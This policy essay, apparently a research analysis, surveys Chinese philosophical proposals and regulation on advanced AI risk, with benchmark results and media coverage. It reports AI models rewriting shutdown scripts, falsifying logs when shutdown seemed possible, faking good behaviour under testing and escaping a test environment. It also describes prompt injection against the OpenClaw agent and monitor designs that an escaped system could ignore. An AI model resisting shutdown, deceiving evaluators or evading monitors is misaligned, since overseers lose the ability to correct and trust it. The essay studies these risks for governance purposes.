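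Zeng's slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, give this ideal a Confucian form. They model superintelligence on the *junzi*, the exemplary person of the *Analects*, along with the Daoist "man of pure soul" and the Buddha. Mencius believed that everyone is born with the beginnings of compassion, so anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm. Zeng hopes engineers can give a machine the same beginnings.

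No one can yet reliably tell a machine that feels compassion from one that has learned to show it. A model that notices when people are testing it could behave like a *junzi* until the test ended. Zeng's hope is therefore a research goal, and a company could not use it to justify releasing a model. Zeng seems to accept this, because in the interview he puts safety first and says it is "better to slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible.

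Zeng was less cautious in the symbiosis principles that the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published in 2023. He and two colleagues treat future superintelligence as a form of life. They ask humans not to do to it what they would not want it to do to them, which closely echoes Confucius's golden rule. Under the principles, humans should not, for their own overall benefit, challenge the survival of superintelligences as a group unless those superintelligences pose "an extreme existential risk". Superintelligence would help write the laws of the shared society.

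The exception for existential risk is a threshold of sorts, but people could apply it only once the danger was extreme, when the machines might be able to stop them. The rule protects whole groups of machines, so it may leave people free to shut down one faulty system. But the duty to spare machines would still hinder a government that wanted to act early.

### Limits on means, bodies and lifespans

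He Huaihong, a philosopher at Peking University, avoids the question of a machine's character. He is known for "bottom-line ethics" (底线伦理), a short list of duties, such as not killing, that bind everyone whatever they think makes a good life. In a 2018 essay on relations between humans and machines, he applied this approach to AI, arguing that people should first restrict the means that intelligent machines may use, above all violence, and only then worry about teaching them values. He also argued for keeping the machines' abilities small in scale and specialized.

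This has a practical advantage over Zeng's approach, because an inspector can check whether a machine can fire a weapon without a human order but cannot check whether it is kind. But a ban on violence would not stop a system from copying itself or quietly taking over a bank. The limit on its range of abilities might prevent this, but companies have ignored that limit, just as they have ignored JeeLoo Liu's similar call for narrow roles.

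Xia begins with familiar stories about machines that follow orders too literally, such as Bostrom's imagined superintelligence that turns the whole Earth into paperclips. Xia argues that such a machine is too stupid, since anyone with common sense knows that a request for paperclips does not include that. In Xia's account, machines lack common sense because they have no bodies or needs, so nothing matters to them. The solution is to build machines with fragile bodies, which would have to keep themselves going and would develop values of their own. But those values might be hostile to people, so solving the problem of common sense would create the existential risk.

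Xia therefore wants to replace value alignment with "value symbiosis", which rests on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Mutual benefit would have humans and machines occupy separate niches, as species do to avoid competing. Machines could prefer dusty deserts and carry bricks, while people keep the sunny plains and write poems. People should also keep producing something that machines need, such as electricity, and should not let a superintelligence control all production or become more general than humans. Mutual recognition would have each side respect the other's values for their own sake, since people fight over recognition as well as resources.

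Keeping machines dependent on people is the most useful idea here, because it gives people leverage over a system that no longer obeys, but that dependence may not last. A superintelligence would be at least as general as a human being, so it could learn to run a power station. The division of labor also looks outdated, since AI learned to write poems before it could reliably carry bricks. The models in TC260's examples did not misread the order to stop. Xia ends by leaving open whether to halt innovation or continue while adjusting to each new risk.

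The newest proposal, Sun and Wang's *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (2026), describes "reverse value alignment," in which people start to adopt the values of AI. Sun and Wang describe three stages. In the first, value deception, a model fakes good behavior during testing, or a company markets it as ethical when it is not, and people lower their guard. In the second, transfer of sovereignty, users learn to phrase their thoughts in ways that suit a machine and rely on it for moral guidance. In the third, reverse colonization, society favors whatever a computer can calculate and marginalizes everything else. People would then be in charge only in name, and Sun and Wang compare them to Hegel's master, who comes to depend on the servant and ends up less free.

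Sun and Wang's account adds to the *Qiushi* essay's warning that people will stop judging for themselves. If people's standards move toward the machine's, a survey might show perfect agreement between human and machine values just when people have lost the ability to object. Sun and Wang offer little evidence of how far this has gone, though researchers could measure it by asking heavy and light users the same moral questions every year.

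Their remedy combines two ideas that fit together poorly. They want people to accept AI as a second subject, equal to humanity, but they also want designers to give every system four limits: a lifespan, set by a function that gradually degrades its performance until it stops working; a boundary on what it can understand and do; a cap on its size, computing power and use of data; and a check on its influence over society. They reason that human values grew out of short and fragile lives, so a machine without those limits could not share them.

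It would be strange to treat an AI as an equal and also build an expiry date into it. Sun and Wang partly avoid this problem by saying that equality is only a way of thinking and that present AI is at most a "quasi-subject". Limits such as an expiry date and a cap on computing power are worth having even if AI is just a tool. The cap is probably the best of them, because a regulator can inspect a data center, whereas an escaped system might remove its own expiry date.

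### A contract with a superintelligence

In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, the English edition of the Fudan report on superintelligence, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) go furthest in treating the machine as a party with standing. They propose an "intelligent contract" that humans and machines both keep revising, and they think the future of human-machine relations is not a question of who controls whom.

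They also describe a mechanism. While an AI system works, a monitor compares how badly two models predict each new piece of text or data. One is the model in use, with prediction error ℓₜ at step t, and the other is a reference model that people have calibrated, with error rₜ. The monitor adds up the differences and interrupts the system when

Σ(ℓₜ − rₜ) > τ

where τ is a tolerance that people set in advance. A large total is supposed to mean that the situation has gone beyond the ethical rules the system knows.

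A separate program then checks for conflicting duties. If one rule requires a rescue robot to break down a door and another forbids damage to property, the program marks the order as both true and false, which ordinary logic does not allow, and suspends it. A committee of philosophers, lawyers and AI scientists decides the case with input from the public, and engineers add the ruling to the system's rules. Yang and colleagues aim to catch more than 90 percent of moral conflicts this way.

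This is the most detailed procedure in the Chinese philosophical writing on superintelligence, and it answers the complaint that such writing has no thresholds. But τ measures surprise, not danger. A plan to make nerve gas, written in the style of a chemistry textbook, might produce little surprise in either model, while a harmless question in a rare dialect might trigger the monitor. A target of 90 percent would also allow the monitor to miss one conflict in ten. The most important problem is that the procedure works only if the system stops when the monitor signals it to, which a machine that has escaped control would not do.

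The contract has a similar weakness. The Fudan group gives humans and a superintelligence equal votes because people could not enforce a command, but they could not enforce a vote either. A superintelligence that lost a vote would need some other reason to accept the result, and that reason might also have led it to obey a command. A system that can copy itself could also multiply its votes. And it is hard to see how a human committee can have the final say over conflicts if the machine has an equal say over the rules.

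Part of the difficulty is that the group's subject is broader than catastrophe. In the earlier article *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) distinguished the "catastrophic risk" that scientists discuss from the "ontological risk" that social scientists discuss, which concerns changes in how people exist. The 2026 report is mainly about ontological risk. Its leading case is an American man who killed himself after forming an emotional bond with a chatbot, which the group interprets as a failure of the relationship, not of the software. A contract that both sides keep revising is a reasonable response to unhealthy attachment, but a poor defense against a system that does not need people's agreement.

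### Which of these arguments are Confucian?

| Thinker | What advanced AI would be | Main premises | Confucian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | A possible rival that can rewrite itself | Logic and the theory of computation; *tianxia* | Mostly not |
| He Huaihong | A human product with dangerous powers | Universal minimum duties | Partly |
| Zeng | A living partner | The *junzi*, with Daoist and Buddhist ideals | Yes, among others |
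| Xia | Something like another species | Phenomenology, Western theories of recognition, posthumanism | No |
| Sun and Wang | A second subject | Hegel, Heidegger and the sociologist Bruno Latour | No |
| Yang and colleagues | A party to a contract | Hobbes, T. M. Scanlon and Peter Sloterdijk; the *Book of Changes* and Han Feizi | Mostly not |

He Huaihong is a borderline case because his earlier work on conscience reinterpreted Confucian virtues, such as compassion and sincerity, as duties for everyone in a modern society. His limits on machines do not depend on that work, and a follower of Kant could accept them all.

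The Fudan group also uses the Chinese classics, but not to argue for harmony. It takes from the *Book of Changes* the line that hoarfrost underfoot means solid ice is coming, which is a good argument for acting at the first sign of danger. Its other classical source, Han Feizi, was a fierce critic of the Confucians.

The word "harmony" does not reliably show that an argument is Confucian. Xia promises a "harmonious symbiosis" of human and machine values in an abstract that does not draw on Confucius. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, defend a "harmonious society" of humans and AI with evolutionary theory and game theory. Counting such phrases would greatly overstate how much these writers use Confucianism.

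None of the six argues in these works from mutual adjustment to a limit on what companies may build. Zeng comes closest, but uses harmony to argue that people should behave better. The 2023 principles warn that if people cannot live in harmony with other forms of life, a superintelligence will be less likely to live in harmony with people. That is a good reason for self-improvement, which is a very Confucian place to start, but a laboratory could accept it and still train its next model on schedule. Zeng's clearest call for restraint, in the interview with China Daily, is based on uncertainty and irreversible harm, and accepting it doesn't require any Confucian ideas.

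## Which risks get rules, tests and publicity

How a Chinese developer handles a dangerous model depends more on the rules it must obey, the tests its models take, and the dangers officials discuss in public than on arguments for restraint, which don't oblige it to do anything. If the slogan draws attention toward social benefit and political order, as the sceptics claim, we would expect all three to cover catastrophic risk poorly.

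### Binding rules, voluntary texts and drafts

The Interim Measures of 2023 and their content tests are still the main hurdle for a public chatbot. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with one mark that people can see and another inside the file. Labels address one of Wen Ping's worries in *Qiushi*, that people will lose the ability to tell real content from fabricated content, but they don't stop a model from giving correct instructions for making a virus.

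The newest binding rules cover AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. The CAC and four other agencies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, the day *Qiushi* published Wen's essay. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and a child under 14 needs a parent's consent. AI Safety in China found that the agencies had strengthened child protection since their December draft but relaxed much of the rest. The draft required a human to take over in emergencies, such as when a user talks of suicide. The final text requires companies to step in with help and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The rules do not cover tutoring bots and office assistants, and they encourage companion services for childcare and the elderly.

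This is "people-centered" in a literal sense, since the agencies promote a use of AI and protect the users it is most likely to hurt. It also shows that officials can turn a humanist worry about attachment to machines into law in about seven months when they can easily picture the victim.

Of China's binding rules, the ethics review measures of April 2026 offer the most scope for addressing catastrophic risk. Universities, research institutes and companies must now have a committee review an AI project before it goes ahead. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the ten departments removed that exception. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. China's general ethics rules of 2023 name three kinds of AI project for such a review: systems that join people to machines and strongly affect their behavior, emotions or health; algorithms that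 can mobilize the public or guide its thinking; and highly autonomous decision systems in settings where safety or health is at stake. A committee could use the last category to question an agent that runs a power grid. It would have more trouble applying that category to a general-purpose model, which has no particular setting until somebody deploys it.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has one article on AI. Under it, the state is to support research, training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and supervision, and promote AI's use. The article adds no new duties for developers.

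| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main concern | Weapons or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Content and data in public services | No specific duty |
| Labeling rules, 2025 | Binding | Fabricated content | None |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Binding | Growth and supervision of AI | General risk monitoring by the state |
| Ethics review measures, 2026 | Binding | Projects before they start | Possible in an expert review |
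| AI companion rules, 2026 | Binding | Children and emotionally vulnerable users | None |
| Emergency response guidelines, 2025 | Voluntary | What to do in an incident | Brief mention |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Voluntary | Almost every kind of AI risk | Detailed, but no result that stops a model |
| Model AI Law 4.0, 2026 | Scholars' outline | A general AI law | Developers must prevent catastrophic crises |

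Texts that say more about catastrophe are less binding. AI Safety in China says the emergency response guidelines lay a foundation of procedures and institutions but only briefly mention the risks of the most advanced AI. A company could therefore follow them closely and have a plan for a data leak but not for a model that copies itself.

Chinese regulation of the most advanced AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, summarizes an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, that makes these points. This approach may work in careful laboratories, but it does little to deter careless ones.

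Legal scholars have proposed rules for catastrophic risk. Early in 2026, the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences that includes Zhou Hui outlined a new version of its model AI law. Developers of foundation models would have to monitor and assess risks and take technical measures against catastrophic crises that could result from loss of control or cascading failures. These duties would also cover agents. The outline identifies a danger, how it could arise and who is responsible, and lacks only a threshold. AI Safety in China also reports that scholars at China University of Political Science and Law want a legal framework that holds people accountable for extreme risks.

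A third group, at Nanjing University, released a much shorter draft in April. It would ban certain uses, including terrorism, mass surveillance and the manipulation of minors. It defines high-risk activities mostly by where people use a system, but also by capabilities such as social mobilization and large-scale dissemination. In AI Safety in China's summary, neither the banned uses nor the high-risk activities include a model that resists shutdown. That month, two state media articles argued that conditions for a unified AI law were "not ripe".

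TC260 can move faster than the legislature. In 2025 Geopolitechs observed that the CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding rules and kept its influence through the committee's yearly Framework. In March 2026 TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who told its first meeting to anticipate frontier risks. The committee's priorities for the year, released days later, were the grading of applications, companies' security capabilities, companion services, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could bear on catastrophic risk, but no item is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

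### What CAICT ranks and tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs the most regularly updated of three Chinese safety benchmarks that Ding compared in 2025. In its November 2025 study, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority, judging it severe but unlikely to happen soon. It gave chatbots that leak data in certain industries a medium priority because it considered leaks common, though the harm is fairly small.

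The reasoning is open to two objections. A low likelihood justifies giving a catastrophic risk low priority only if the likelihood is extremely low. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people has an expected toll of a million lives, which should rank it far above data leaks. CAICT also scores the maturity of the technology separately from likelihood, which counts the same fact twice, because immaturity is a main reason to think that loss of control is unlikely soon.

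CAICT's omissions are probably better evidence for the sceptics than its low rankings. AI Safety in China found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the study, and called this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had stressed those dangers in public. CAICT, itself a state body, also comes close to the sceptics' view when it observes that foreign safety tests tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

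CAICT does test for serious misuse in one area, cyberattacks. It assessed 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. When people without expertise asked for attack code in plain language, they got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. Models refused fewer than 40 percent of the more advanced attacks on their safeguards. When testers gave them existing code and asked for a malicious version, the models resisted 53.7 percent of the time.

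A regulator could use figures like these to set a release threshold, for example by blocking any model that gives novices working attack code more than once in a hundred attempts. But companies choose whether to register for CAICT's tests, and ChinAI notes that CAICT reports most results without naming the model. When a model is not named, customers cannot tell from the results that they should avoid it, and its developer has less reason to fix it.

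Content control also extends to safety testing. In the same study, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group examined the written reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model produces before it answers. They found sensitive categories in 6 percent of cases and called this a "new type of content security risk". In other countries, safety researchers read a model's reasoning mainly to check whether it is planning something its users don't want. Training a model to keep sensitive topics out of its reasoning may make that reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

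CAICT's attention to loss of control has been inconsistent. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, covered topics including an appeal for power and an inclination against humanity, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The update for early 2025 reported only hallucinations, and in one round all 15 models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. The slogan did not change in that period, so it can't explain why the tests narrowed. A simpler explanation is that hallucinations are easy to count and customers complain about them.

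On 10 February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark, with a new category for frontier safety. The category covers self-awareness, deception, misuse in dangerous fields and loss of control, which CAICT had ranked near the bottom less than three months earlier. CAICT has put little of this change into practice so far. The first results of 2026 were about agents on phones and other devices, which produced little harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. According to AI Safety in China, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark. They included AI smartphones, development platforms and the share of coding that AI can do alone.

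### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI, which publishes AI Safety in China and has no official power over developers, runs the most direct public tests for catastrophic risk in China. Its monitoring platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and gives each model a risk index for each. The index combines what a model can do with how well its safeguards hold, so a very capable model can still get a low risk score.

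*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the platform's first results, which cover the year to autumn 2025. Over that year, the highest index reached by any model rose 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every field. Those for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models rose early in the year, then fell back for cyberattacks.

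In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tests. The May difference between misuse and loss of control is more informative because it matches where developers feel pressure. Companies hear quickly from customers and police when criminals use their models, but they get no complaints about a model that would resist shutdown in a situation that has not yet arisen.

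Concordia AI's most detailed public test, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), assesses a single model for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the test and agreed on the fee in advance, but had no say over the findings. Concordia sent requests to the model through its public interface, with and without extra guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and with models from Z.ai, Moonshot and OpenAI.

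The DeepSeek model was less dangerous than the most capable models in all five fields. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat the human baseline on some biology tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work. It showed little ability to copy or improve itself. But in the shutdown test, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them.

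The 40 percent matters more for a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Guardrails of this kind are separate from the model, so a person who downloads it can leave them off. The safeguards inside the model also weakened when attackers adapted their prompts to get past them, with safety scores falling by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored between 18 and 47 points and helped most with biological risks.

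The shutdown figures could be too high or too low. Concordia AI often saw signs that the model had recognized the test, and advises caution about the results. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or it might play along with what looks like a story about a rebellious machine. If 0813 in the model's name is a date, Concordia also published its findings too late to inform the release decision, about fifteen weeks after that version appeared.

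University researchers are doing more of this work too. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). In one of the papers from early 2026, researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile tested ten leading models in dilemmas where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some falsified logs when shutdown seemed possible, and some bent the rules to serve their users. Models with better reasoning did not behave better, but they openly justified their violations instead of using deception.

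### What developers did in autumn 2026

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives differing views of how seriously Chinese developers took such dangers in July. Alvin Wang Graylin heard that laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with the rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Paul Triolo, who also attended the conference, thought this was beginning to change. He was impressed by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's methods for testing models and agents, but found little sign that it could demand access to a company's model before release.

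Both accounts rest on conversations at one event, and later developments soon gave Triolo's more support. In the autumn, AI Safety in China reported on a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek commissioned the Concordia assessment. By December, Thorbecke (2026) was arguing in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry could no longer easily treat safety as a secondary concern.

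Moonshot took the most substantial step. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data before releasing it in October. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Removing the material suits an open-weight model better than adding an external guardrail, which users can switch off, although a determined user could try to train the knowledge back in. TC260 recommended the same approach in 2024 for data on weapons of mass destruction.

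The size of the effect is less encouraging. The previous Kimi model scored 33 percent on the same test, and the new one scored 81 percent, a rise of 48 points. Without the removal the rise would have been 57.5 points, so the removal prevented about a sixth of it. Moonshot then published the weights in November. Its method made the model somewhat less dangerous than it might have been, but did not address whether a model that scores 81 percent is safe to give away, as a threshold would have.

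No binding Chinese rule names catastrophic risk, so the companies took these steps for other reasons. American officials were watching Chinese open models closely, foreign customers were buying them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had shown what could go wrong. The companies may also have expected regulation. By July, Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. By late October, China had new export controls on AI.

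### How official media retold Xi's speech

In Shanghai, Xi asked for AI to stay "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". Four official retellings from the following weeks, all available in English, treat those words differently:

| Retelling | "Secure and controllable", or close to it | "Human control" | "Loss of control" | What fills most of the space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
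| CCTV News, 18 July | Yes | No | Yes, once | Chinese AI policy and global cooperation |
| People's Daily, 23 July | Yes | No | No | Cooperation, exports and aid |
| People's Daily, 27 July | Yes | No | No | Uses of AI in China and abroad |
| People's Daily, 14 August | Yes | Yes | Not in its passage on risk | Open-source models and cooperation |

All four use the broad word "controllable" or a relative of it, and only the CCTV program repeats the warning about losing control, in the narrator's closing passage. The program's four experts explain almost everything else in the speech, but none of them discusses this warning, its most alarming sentence. One of the experts, Xue Lan, co-wrote the warning in *Science* about an irreversible loss of control. On the program, Xue spoke about history, developing countries, and languages and cultures that AI represents poorly. The editors may have cut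 other remarks.

The lack of detail on safety in People's Daily's *Working together to advance AI for the positive* (2026) has a partly innocent explanation. The writer, He Yin, sums up each of Xi's four observations in about one line, using Xi's own headings, and the safety heading is "secure and controllable". But He Yin had room elsewhere to repeat all of Xi's offers to developing countries and to add examples of AI clinics in Saudi Arabia and self-driving technology in Singapore's logistics industry.

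People's Daily's *AI partnership for a brighter future* (2026) lists fragmented governance, biased algorithms, ethical concerns and digital divides as challenges. Its examples of AI use include a system in Inner Mongolia that recognizes cattle faces and has reduced disease among the cattle by 20 percent. The article says these uses reflect the principle that technology should serve human needs. This fits the sceptics' first claim well, since the commentator illustrates a people-centered principle only with benefits.

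The August article, People's Daily's *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), is the most revealing about the slogan. It starts with a comparison from *The New York Times* between treating advanced AI like nuclear weapons, which call for strict control, and treating it like nuclear energy, with manageable risks and open sharing. The article says China's answer is that AI should be "people-centered and used for the benefit of all". It then praises the release of Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-source model. In the same month, that model got out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

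Here an official newspaper uses half of the slogan to argue for openness over strict control, as the sceptics would expect. But the article also has the strongest passage on precaution in the three from *People's Daily*. It cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's view that policymakers must follow the precautionary principle as AI grows more capable, and says this agrees with China's belief that AI must always remain under human control. It also quotes Confucius on harmony without uniformity, but in a passage about cultural exchange, far from the one on risk.

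These four texts are weak evidence of what people in China hear, because the sample is small and the English edition of *People's Daily* is for foreigners, whom the government wants to impress with China's generosity. Officials have not hidden the warning, since the foreign ministry published the speech and state television explained the new Framework in September. But the retellings do show a habit of emphasis. Also in September, Xi repeated in Washington that AI must stay under human control, while Chinese state media, as Lee reports, dismissed American calls to slow down as a "Cold War playbook".

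Official publicity sometimes names a danger of mass death. A November 2025 white paper on arms control from the State Council's information office called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The warning did not cover biology, where a weapon could spread by itself. AI Safety in China suggests that the focus on chemicals may only reflect a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had recently helped host, since Chinese government bodies have mentioned biological risks elsewhere.

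Public opinion is harder to measure. International polls mostly ask whether people expect AI to do good or harm, so they don't show how people would rank an engineered pandemic against fraud or unemployment. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll of 2019, 59 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI mostly to help and only 9 percent expected it mostly to harm. That poll predates ChatGPT, and people who are optimistic about AI in general can still fear a particular outcome. A useful survey would give people in several provinces a list of ten dangers, including a pandemic and a permanent loss of control, and ask which three the government should work on first. If most chose jobs and fraud, officials who neglect catastrophic risks would at least be acting in line with public priorities.

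### The lobster test

OpenClaw is one AI risk that received rules, tests and publicity almost at once. It is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, where it can read files and use other programs. Chinese users nicknamed it the lobster. After it spread rapidly in China, the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on 5 February 2026. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", warning that OpenClaw might also spread misinformation.

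TC260 soon drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent, and an industry alliance tested the cloud services that host it. The "lobster" manual got more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and people forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the March warning more than 100,000 times, according to AI Safety in China. Chinese institutions can therefore react to a new technical danger within weeks, and the public will read about it.

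Rules, tests and publicity all focus more on dangers that people already face. Children's attachment to chatbots, malware written by coding models and files leaked by agents have each received at least two of the three. Biological weapons and loss of control have received a voluntary framework, a benchmark category with few published results, tests by an organization without legal power, and an occasional sentence in the press.

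The sceptics are right about the pattern but only partly right about its cause. Their claim about political order explains why content has the most detailed binding tests, and even the advice about OpenClaw mentioned misinformation, but it does not explain the attention to malware and agents. A simpler explanation is that officials act on harms they can see. If so, they would neglect pandemics and runaway machines about as much under any slogan. The best sign that the slogan adds something of its own is the August article in *People's Daily*, which uses "people-centered" to argue against treating AI like a weapon.

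If this account is right, officials may take loss of control more seriously as minor cases pile up. The box on shutdown evasion appeared in the Framework after testers had reported such behavior, and Moonshot cut its model's hacking skills after a summer of AI break-ins. An engineered pandemic may not begin with a minor case, so waiting for visible harm is a much worse policy for biological risks.

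### What binds developers elsewhere

Other countries also put visible harms first, so a fair test compares China's requirements with theirs. Since August 2025, European Union law has required companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

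The five areas in Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek closely match that list, and the assessment's title uses the EU's term, "systemic risk". In 2026 the European AI Office chose Concordia as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on outside evaluators. European law may therefore have influenced the best public test of a Chinese model more than the Chinese slogan did.

In the United States, the federal framework for the most advanced models is officially voluntary. Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI agents covert cooperation* explains that the government has nevertheless tried several times to restrict access to particular models, first by calling a supplier a security risk and then through export controls. ChinaTalk quotes a description of the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Such a system can stop a dangerous model, but developers cannot know in advance what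 will trigger a restriction. Since January 2026, a binding California law has required large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines to include help with biological weapons and a model that evades its developer's control.

On paper, Europe and California are ahead of China, because their binding rules name the two dangers that China leaves to voluntary texts. The difference is smaller in practice, since Europe and California let companies set most of their own limits. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- for existential safety, and most received a D or lower. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line, some of them because competitors might not pause.

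Not all Chinese developers are at the bottom on openness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Z.ai with disclosing more about its risk assessments than before, though the index's reviewers thought disclosures across the industry still fell short. A Chinese laboratory that copied the leading American ones would probably test and publish more, but none of them has made a firm promise to stop that it could copy.
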